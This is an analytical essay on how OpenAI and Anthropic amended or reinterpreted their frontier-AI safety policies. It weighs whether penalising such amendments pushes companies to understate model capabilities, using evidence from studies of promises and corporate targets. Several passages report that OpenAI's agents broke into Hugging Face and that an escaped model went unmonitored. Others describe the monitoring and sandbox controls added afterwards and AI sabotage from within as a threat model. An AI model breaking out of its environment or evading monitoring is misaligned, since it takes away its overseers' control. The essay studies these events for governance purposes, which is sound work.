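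Two other changes do not appear in the twelve-item changelog. In a new footnote, OpenAI says that models it derives from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. It also dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. OpenAI now works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if that testing is available and feasible.

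### A rule that changed without an amendment

A company can also change what a policy requires by changing how it reads the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that OpenAI's policy required safeguards at that level against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability.

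The words OpenAI relied on appear in its policy's description of the risk. The list of required safeguards, in the next column of the same table, calls for protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use but does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, since a safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it, but most people would not reach that reading from the list alone.

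The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models had reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition. Readers could not have learned of this disagreement from a redline or changelog, because the text had not changed, and they found out only when OpenAI had to defend a decision.

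### OpenAI's stricter rules in 2026

OpenAI tightened its practices after the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Code written by models must now run in more isolated environments, and OpenAI added controls so that breaking into one system does not by itself give a model access to the internet.

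OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models use tools. The new system covers all use of Astra with tools, and all such training and testing for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

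These rules are stricter than what came before, but OpenAI introduced them in a blog post and said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework later. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached "Critical" capability, but it had not published the update when it judged that Astra had reached that level. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

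Under the existing framework, OpenAI must also "halt further development" once a model reaches "Critical", until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra and let some continue under the strictest new controls. It can argue that those controls are the required standard, but outsiders have no agreed text to test this against because the framework never said what the standard would contain.

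A rule in a blog post can protect people as well as a rule in a policy if the company follows it, but it is easier to abandon because OpenAI could relax it without amending a policy or writing a changelog entry. It also won't appear in studies that compare policy documents. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published a new version of its framework since April 2025, so Zhu's counts include none of the summer's tightening. The true balance probably leans somewhat more toward strengthening than the counts suggest.

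OpenAI's commitments are now spread across several documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had broken up its preparedness team in July, shortly before it slowed work on Astra, but found no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

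### Whether strengthening gets the same attention

News outlets mostly presented the August rules as a consequence of the break-in. Constantin's article stated in a subheading that the escaped model "was never being monitored". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also tied the changes to the incident, though it reported OpenAI's statement that they were part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable. Fortune (2026) gave the company more credit, noting that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. It also noted that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pause at this point, which made the pause look more like following existing policy than going beyond it.

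In November OpenAI described further measures, including monitoring of all internal use of its models with tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) again mentioned the incident in its headline, four months after it happened.

Tightening therefore got attention but little praise. This is partly fair, because a company that strengthens its rules after its own agents have broken into another company is repairing a failure, and readers have good reason to ask why the rules were weaker before. The loosening of April 2025 drew some praise as well as criticism, so observers don't always punish one direction and reward the other.

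OpenAI's case is a poor test of how people treat strengthening, because the break-in would have been news whatever OpenAI did afterwards. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision would be a better test, since it strengthened more commitments than it loosened and did not follow a similar scandal. Companies could also make it easier for others to give them credit by clearly announcing the commitments they strengthen. They did not do this for about half of them, and journalists who work from a company's own summary are unlikely to find those changes.

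## How costly pledges affect judgements of capability

If a safety commitment applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold, a company can escape it by concluding that its model has not reached the threshold. The company does not have to amend or reinterpret the commitment. Harsh reactions to amendments make this conclusion more tempting, because they make it more damaging for the company to change the policy openly.

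### An invented example

Suppose a company has promised strict safeguards, including a long delay, for any model above a threshold, and its newest model has just passed it. Complying would cost the company 100, in whatever unit it uses. Openly amending the policy would cost 30 in lost goodwill and recruits. The company could also understate what the model can do, which would cost 50 if someone found out. With a 40% chance of discovery, the expected cost of understating is

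0.4 × 50 = 20

The company loses least by understating capability, which has an expected loss of 20, compared with 30 for amending its pledge openly. Critics who dislike amendments might double the penalty for amending to 60, but the company would still understate. Doubling the chance of discovery to 80% works better because it raises the expected loss from understating to 40. The company then prefers to amend openly, and the public at least learns that it has loosened its promise.

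The company still doesn't comply. Even if discovery were certain, understating would cost 50, half as much as complying. Complying becomes the cheapest option only if both alternatives cost more than 100 or the safeguards become much cheaper.

| Situation | Comply | Amend openly | Understate | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | 20 | Understate |
| Penalty for amending doubles | 100 | 60 | 20 | Understate |
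| Chance of discovery doubles | 100 | 30 | 40 | Amend openly |
| 80% chance of discovery, with penalties of 110 for amending and 130 for understating | 100 | 110 | 104 | Comply |
| Original penalties, cheaper safeguards | 15 | 30 | 20 | Comply |

Few companies would make this calculation deliberately. When the evidence about a model is ambiguous, staff can settle on the reassuring reading without lying, and any understatement is hard to prove later, which lowers the chance of discovery. Ambiguity also makes very high penalties for understatement risky, because they would punish honest mistakes too, and a company that feared them might test its models less. The example leaves out the harm to the public, which a careful company would also take into account.

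### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky says that before Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" there to find that models could not help create advanced biological weapons or automate research, and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Anthropic's policy would have required it to slow down or stop if it had declared that a model had either ability. He thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would do the public little good. He does not think Anthropic actually made "unreasonable calls".

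His testimony about the pressure is fairly credible because it embarrasses his employer, although it also supports the policy change he led. His view that no bad judgement resulted is weaker evidence, because he was advising on the policy at the time and people often don't notice when they favour a convenient reading of ambiguous evidence.

Karnofsky also predicted that employees would find it easier to write honest Risk Reports once the company no longer faced "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences" for reaching certain conclusions. Comparing Anthropic's judgements before and after February 2026 is a rough test of this prediction.

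### Judgements under the stricter policy

Well before 2026, Anthropic changed what its thresholds triggered. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and operate on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. It said it no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required the ASL-3 safeguards.

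The same revision required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. It also replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates of how further development would affect a model's abilities. These looser methods left more room for a convenient judgement, but Anthropic now had to act if it could not make that case.

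That rule affected a decision in May 2025. Anthropic's biology results were ambiguous, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make the case for safety. A company determined to understate its models' abilities could have cited the ambiguity as a reason to wait.

Anthropic's conduct here counts against the idea that costly commitments always distort judgement, but Anthropic also said it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. This resembles the last row of the example's table, where the company complies because the safeguards are cheap.

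On May 14, 2025, shortly before it activated the safeguards, Anthropic made them easier to implement by narrowing the security standard they had to meet. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (very capable employees working for a foreign government) from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

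For biological weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without protections, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, it thought the main danger was AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

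These are sensible arguments, but none depended on anything that happened in May 2025. Anthropic could have made them seven months earlier, when it last clarified which attackers the standard covered. Karnofsky's account suggests a more practical reason, since he thought protection against sophisticated insiders was unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may have played a part. Anthropic amended the standard openly, recording the change in its changelog, but did so just as the standard was about to apply.

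Anthropic also wrote a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would carry out sabotage (Anthropic, 2025). Its policy did not require the report, because the company had decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It wrote the report to try out the kind of argument it expected to need for later models, and included reviews by METR and by an internal team that stress-tests its alignment work. A company that understates a model's abilities to avoid such work would be unlikely to do it voluntarily.

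### The changed thresholds of 2026

After removing the pledge, Anthropic rewrote two thresholds before its August Risk Report. One covered help with new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set this threshold at AI that could "significantly help" groups such as expert teams with moderate resources. In May 2026 Anthropic changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human experts whose absence is now the main barrier.

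The new test is based on a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team design, produce and release a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise have needed. A model that made every member of the team much faster but could not replace the specialist would not cross the threshold.

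Another part of the definition became stricter. The February version covered weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the newer one covers weapons that could do comparable damage. The amendment moved the threshold in both directions, so a model below the new threshold may not have crossed the old one.

The change still mattered to Anthropic's conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company wrote that its models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. The statement about significant help closely matches the wording Anthropic had dropped in May. Anthropic said it made the amendment "to better track the threat model of concern".

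Crossing this threshold would not have forced a pause. The current policy would instead require Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Anthropic may have narrowed the threshold to avoid these duties, which would mean that its judgement was still under pressure after the threat of a pause was removed. It may also have done so because the new wording describes the danger better, which would be ordinary learning. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the duties.

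The definition of automated research changed more often. In February, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic had written a longer definition that could be met in two ways. The first was met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second was met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much to the research. For the second, automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

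Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. In a hypothetical normal year, computing power triples and better methods make training three times as efficient, so a model's effective resources grow ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still triples, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods.

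Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to triple the pace of discovery. Better methods come from both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' work, so tripling it without more computing power requires about nine times as much work. Allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guessed that the figure at Anthropic was now around ten. Employees informally reported about twelve. A threshold based on researchers' productivity would therefore be much easier to cross than one based on overall progress.

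The July definition also made clear that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI restores that pace, then AI has doubled progress compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic argued that this should not count because the pace might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic process in which AI improves itself.

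The distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the timing was awkward, because the new definition took effect on July 8, 2026, one week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed the company's models. Those models were close enough to the threshold for its exact wording to matter.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new research definition harder to follow but acceptable. He thought the biological one described a reasonable main scenario, but worried about looking only at that one. If a leading AI company's model crosses a threshold harmlessly, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects such a company to act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss. In both cases, he expects the company's judgement to matter more than its written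 rules.

### The August estimate of research speed

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also corrected its February judgement about biological weapons. For eleven months, filters against such weapons had been switched off on platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the February risk as "low" instead of the "very low" it originally published.

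Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. Karnofsky had predicted this kind of candour. Neither revised rating obliged the company to stop anything. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back one powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly.

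Anthropic was less forthcoming about research speed. In its public report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

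METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore defensible, although its public wording hid how close the call had been. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so an honest person could have reached either conclusion.

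METR had been more critical of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, which argued that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, so removing the pledge had not immediately produced well-supported judgements. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report, and recommended that readers use the original.

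### A forecast that triggered a commitment

Anthropic's judgement changed in November 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to say that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. On November 10 it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

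In a safety document published a day earlier for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. One was about a single model and the other about where the company expected its research to go.

A forecast had therefore triggered a safety commitment. There is a good argument for allowing this, because test scores show that research has sped up only after the faster research has produced new models. A company that waits for the scores may strengthen its safeguards too late. Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

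Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had kept METR from publishing some material, including its forecasts for those models. If Anthropic later lowers its expectations, readers will not be able to tell whether new evidence or the cost of the safeguards changed its mind.

The determination required little new work from Anthropic. Most of the measures it plans at this threshold were already goals in its Roadmap, and it had finished one, an improved search for jailbreaks, in October (Anthropic, 2026). A duty to delay would also depend on what the company knew about its rivals. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

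### Whether candour followed looser consequences

The order of events fits Karnofsky's prediction. He felt pressure to find that no model had crossed the highest research threshold when crossing it would have meant a pause. Within nine months of removing that consequence, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met.

| Date | What crossing the threshold would have required | What Anthropic concluded |
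|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, at reasonable cost | It could not rule out the danger, so it activated them |
| August 2026 | Mostly safety work it already planned | Research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| November 2026 | The same | It met the threshold, because of the models it expected |

But the last two rows weaken this explanation. Anthropic had the same policy in August and November, so looser consequences cannot explain why its conclusion changed between those months. Several other changes could explain it.

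The most obvious explanation is that AI research really did speed up. Anthropic had three more months of evidence and a new generation of models, and its July estimate had already been close to the threshold.

Outsiders had also become more likely to detect a false denial. On November 5, five days before the determination, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic presumably knew roughly what they were beforehand, because it had the right to redact confidential material. On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. If METR's staff could say so publicly, Anthropic would have gained little by denying it.

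The share sale gave Anthropic another reason to warn about the threshold, because companies can be liable to investors for misleading statements or omissions in a prospectus. Its lawyers would have wanted this warning whether or not crossing the threshold had consequences for safety. A company selling shares may also benefit from telling investors that AI is speeding up its research, in which case the admission was not costly.

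OpenAI's policy called for a halt in development at its "Critical" threshold, yet the company concluded in September that its Astra model had reached that level. The prospect of a halt did not prevent this unwelcome judgement, but OpenAI allowed some work on Astra to continue under strict controls, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had made their abilities hard to deny.

Anthropic's record therefore supports a limited version of Karnofsky's claim. Looser consequences probably made it easier to admit that a model was dangerous, but the clearest admission came when outsiders had access to the evidence and the company faced legal liability. Outside access makes understatement more likely to be discovered, and liability increases the penalty if it is. Understating becomes unattractive for the same reasons in the invented example.

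Anthropic's policy requires external review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it or Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decides that no model has crossed it, the policy does not require the review that could correct the mistake unless the Trust asks for one. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report. METR examined the research section under a separate arrangement with Anthropic.

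### When amendments cost nothing

One response is to stop penalising companies for amending their pledges. Companies would then have little reason to understate what their models can do, because they could change any rule that became inconvenient. But people could no longer use the pledges to predict how companies will behave.

Suppose keeping a pledge would cost a careful company 10, because it would do most of the safety work anyway, and a careless company 100. Making the pledge earns either company 25 in goodwill. If companies can amend the pledge for free, the careless company will make it, gain the 25 and drop the pledge when its model reaches the threshold. Both companies make the pledge, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

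If the penalty for amending is 30 and understating is impossible, the careless company would lose 5 by making the pledge, so it will not pledge. The careful company still gains 15. The penalty makes the pledge informative, which benefits careful companies as much as it benefits the public.

If the careless company can understate its model's abilities at an expected cost of 20, as in the earlier example, it again earns 5 by making the pledge. Readers then can't distinguish the two companies, even though amendments carry a penalty. Raising the chance of discovery from 40% to 80% raises the expected cost of understating to 40, and readers can distinguish the companies again. A penalty for amending is therefore useful only if someone can also check the company's judgements.

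Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules. If they never could, he writes, "the rules have to never be strict". But he wants a much higher standard for changes, especially those a company makes in response to a pending event, and he thinks companies should make some real sacrifices to keep a rule even when it now looks foolish. He made this argument about thresholds, but it applies equally well to the safeguards that thresholds trigger.

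His emphasis on timing suggests a way to reduce both distortions. People could react mildly when a company amends a rule long before it is likely to apply, and harshly when it does so just before a model crosses the threshold. A company that foresaw trouble would then have a reason to say so early. By this test, Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 deserves more suspicion than such a short amendment otherwise would, because it came just before the safeguards took effect. This test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know how close a company's unreleased models are to a threshold.

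### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

Another option is to tie the commitment to a number, so that the company doesn't make the judgement itself. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

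Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Anyone with access to a model and an agreed set of texts can calculate its perplexity, so a company would find it harder to decide that a threshold does not apply.

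Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

This last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company approaching a perplexity limit could stop improving its pretraining, put its computing power into reinforcement learning, and build a far more capable model that stayed within the limit. It could do this while reporting the model's perplexity accurately.

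## Evidence from experiments and other fields

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people react when an AI company revises a forecast or a safety pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' conduct against the promises they made to the US government in 2023, but it doesn't measure public opinion. Most of the useful evidence comes from research on other kinds of promises and predictions.

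The closest AI study is an experiment on safeguards in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). About 770 members of the public imagined working at a tech company and coming to believe that its most advanced model was capable of subjective experience. In the control group, 34% opposed the project, compared with 60% of people who considered a version without safeguards and 30% of those who considered a version with them. If people react to revisions in the same way, a company will lose more support by removing a safeguard than it gains by adding one. But the scenario involved no promises, and people may object to a missing safeguard whether or not a company had pledged it.

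### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

In *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding* (2014), the behavioural researchers Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley tested whether people reward others for doing more than they promised. In one experiment, described by Chicago Booth, 60 students earned money for each puzzle they solved, up to 40. They did not have time to finish alone, so each had a helper who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told some helpers to solve five, some ten and some fifteen.

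In a study of promises, students gained as much money when a helper solved five more puzzles than promised as they lost when the helper solved five fewer, but their opinions of the helpers did not match these gains and losses. According to the study's abstract, which CME Outfitters reproduces, people judged a broken promise harshly but an exceeded one no better than a kept one. The same pattern appeared when people recalled real promises or imagined hypothetical ones. A final experiment suggested that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue the extra effort.

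Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* gives some of the happiness ratings, on a scale from −5 to 5. At the time, a kept promise scored about 4, an exceeded one 3 and a broken one −3. When people thought back later, a kept promise scored 3, an exceeded one 3.5 and a broken one −2.

These numbers favour low promises. Suppose a company is certain to finish a basic safeguard by March and has a 70% chance of finishing an advanced one. If it promises only the basic safeguard, it will exceed its promise 70% of the time and merely keep it otherwise, for an average rating of

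0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3

If it promises the advanced one, the average is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.9

The bolder promise gets a higher expected rating only if the company is at least 88% sure of keeping it. Anthropic was only "moderately" confident about some of its Roadmap goals, so by these ratings, promising them would have been unwise. Karnofsky drew the same lesson from how people treated Anthropic's first policy.

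The calculation assumes that people value a modest promise, when kept, as much as an ambitious one. That may be true in the puzzle experiment, where each student had one helper and no other offer to compare. But AI companies compete for staff who care about safety, and a bold pledge can attract them years before anyone knows whether the company will keep it. The experiments also leave out people who benefit from a safeguard without having heard the promise.

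Gneezy found that people reward someone who exceeds an expectation. She told Time that "promises are not merely expectations", because people treat a promise as a social contract. A company that delivers a safeguard early might therefore get more credit if it had said it expected to finish by March than if it had promised to. Anthropic's Roadmap takes a similar approach. The company met its jailbreak-finding goal early, but there is little sign that outsiders gave it much credit.

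### Leaders who back down

Political scientists have studied broken public commitments mainly through threats of war. An "audience cost" is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs, using survey experiments. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher for a president who threatened to defend an invaded country and then did nothing than for one who stayed out from the start, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another.

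*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) extended the experiment to a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. The 2,226 participants, recruited online, each received one version of the story. In some versions, the president changed course after receiving new information about US interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval | Approval with new information |
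|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| Would send troops | Did not send them | 29% | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent them | 53% | – |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

A president who threatened to send troops and then backed down without an explanation lost 22 points compared with one who stayed out all along. A president who promised to stay out and then sent troops without an explanation lost 12 points compared with one who sent troops as announced. When the president justified the change with new information, the loss for breaking the promise to stay out almost disappeared, and backing down from the threat led to a gain of 14 points.

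Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the effect of new information three years earlier, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Levy and colleagues report that approval in that study was 39% for a president who backed down after citing new information and 33% for one who had never made a threat, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that a good reason can remove most of the penalty for changing course, but it is less clear whether it can earn a leader extra approval.

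This partly supports Karnofsky's view that people should judge amendments on their merits, since ordinary respondents seem to do so. Mowshowitz's view that even a good reason does not excuse a company from the consequences would be stricter than most people's.

But the survey told respondents that the new information existed and that experts agreed, so they did not have to decide whether to believe the president. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it supplied the reasons itself and outside experts disagreed about them. A closer match to the survey would be a company that loosened a safeguard after METR or a government institute had tested it and found it useless. A follow-up survey by Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the explanation separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the new information slightly more than the experts' agreement.

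The study may also give companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may punish a president more for abandoning a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out because a threat specifies exactly what will trigger action and what the action will be. A promise to stay out leaves room for an unspoken "at this time". Respondents were also 8 points more likely to assume that a president who broke a promise to stay out had received new information, even when the survey mentioned none. If this explanation is correct, a company that "may consider" a pause will be punished less for not pausing than one that promised to pause at a stated threshold. The study did not test this by varying the wording, and companies have other reasons to be vague, such as legal risk and real uncertainty about future models.

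Anthropic's old pledge had features of both categories in the experiment. It named a trigger and a response, as the threat did, and committed the company to refrain from something, as the promise to stay out did. The survey therefore cannot show which of the two penalties would be the better guide to Anthropic's case.

A fall in approval also doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to change anyone's behaviour. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A leader who loses 22 points by abandoning a threat might lose more by fighting. An AI company likewise compares the anger it would face for loosening a pledge with what it would lose by keeping it.

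Case studies of real crises have found that these penalties are much rarer than the surveys imply. Publics that did not want a war did not punish leaders who threatened one and then backed down. This supports the earlier suspicion that the audience's own wishes affect how it reacts to a revision.

### Corporate emissions targets due in 2020

Survey respondents are told that a leader has changed course, but in real life many people never find out. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from companies' annual reports to CDP, the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures, and kept only long-term targets that covered at least 80% of a main category of the company's emissions.

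By the end, 633 companies had met their targets and 88 had reported missing them. The other 320, almost a third, had stopped reporting on the target without saying they had met it. The researchers call these targets "disappeared". Finnair's was one of them. In 2020, the airline did not mention the target in its financial statements and had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

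Some companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, so a disappearance was not always an evasion. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to work out the outcome of some of the disappeared targets. The companies would have missed 63% of these and met the rest. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

Both kinds of failure drew little attention. The media covered 3 of the 88 missed targets and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect of a missed target on share prices, the tone of environmental news coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. They checked whether people had excused the failures because of the pandemic or because the targets were ambitious, but neither explained the result. With only 88 failures, these tests could have missed a small penalty. Still, the companies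 had received better coverage and higher ratings when they announced the targets, so they had benefited from promises they could break with little penalty.

Openness may even have made things worse for companies that missed their targets. Only a third of those whose sustainability reports the researchers found had acknowledged the failure in them. That third included all three companies that attracted media coverage (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear). Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected around the time of articles with the missed target in the headline, and FedEx's did about 4.2% worse. Two companies are far too few to show that the articles were the cause. But the researchers warn that people may punish companies that are "forthright about their failure" more than those that hide it.

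This is the best available evidence for quiet abandonment. Anthropic's record contains a similar contrast. In 2024 it softened its pledge to pause and didn't announce the change, but when it later removed the pledge openly, there was an outcry. The removal was also a much larger change, so its openness explains only part of the reaction.

Companies may also learn from each other that missing a target has few consequences. Jiang and colleagues found that firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, as one would expect if some of them never meant to reach the target. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many targets are at risk.

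AI safety commitments may be harder to drop quietly than emissions targets, because only about a dozen developers have published a safety policy and watchdog groups read these policies closely. The Midas Project noticed when xAI missed its deadline, whereas nobody was following a thousand emissions targets with the same care. But a deleted safety commitment can be harder to spot than a missed emissions target. An emissions target has a number and a year, so anyone who remembers it can ask what happened, while finding that a sentence has been removed from a long safety policy takes a line-by-line comparison. The emissions study also measured the reactions of investors, journalists and rating agencies, so it might have missed reactions from employees and former allies, the groups that seem to have cared most about Anthropic's pledge.

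Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions received more news coverage. They disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies in those countries may have faced more pressure to succeed, which would have made dropping a target less damaging than missing it. Stronger pressure on AI companies to keep their pledges could have the same effect unless someone also keeps track of the pledges.

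### Consistency as a sign of skill

Forecasters face a different temptation, to keep an old estimate because changing it might make them look incompetent. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested whether people take consistency as a sign of ability. They asked students to look at two texts for a minute each and estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared. Each text contained 233, and everyone knew that the two counts were equal.

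In one group, 64 estimators competed to be hired by 32 other students for a third task. These employers would earn more if the person they chose was accurate, but they saw only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were. Three-quarters of them chose the more consistent candidate. A candidate whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with 22% for one whose estimates differed by more than 31.

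The estimators expected this. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a second group of 72 students who were paid only for accuracy. In the second group, consistent estimators were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and the total error. This relationship disappeared in the first group because poor estimators had learned to give similar answers twice. Rewarding consistency can therefore make it useless as a sign of skill. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published version of the study, likewise concludes that consistency is associated with skill and that people act consistently because others value it.

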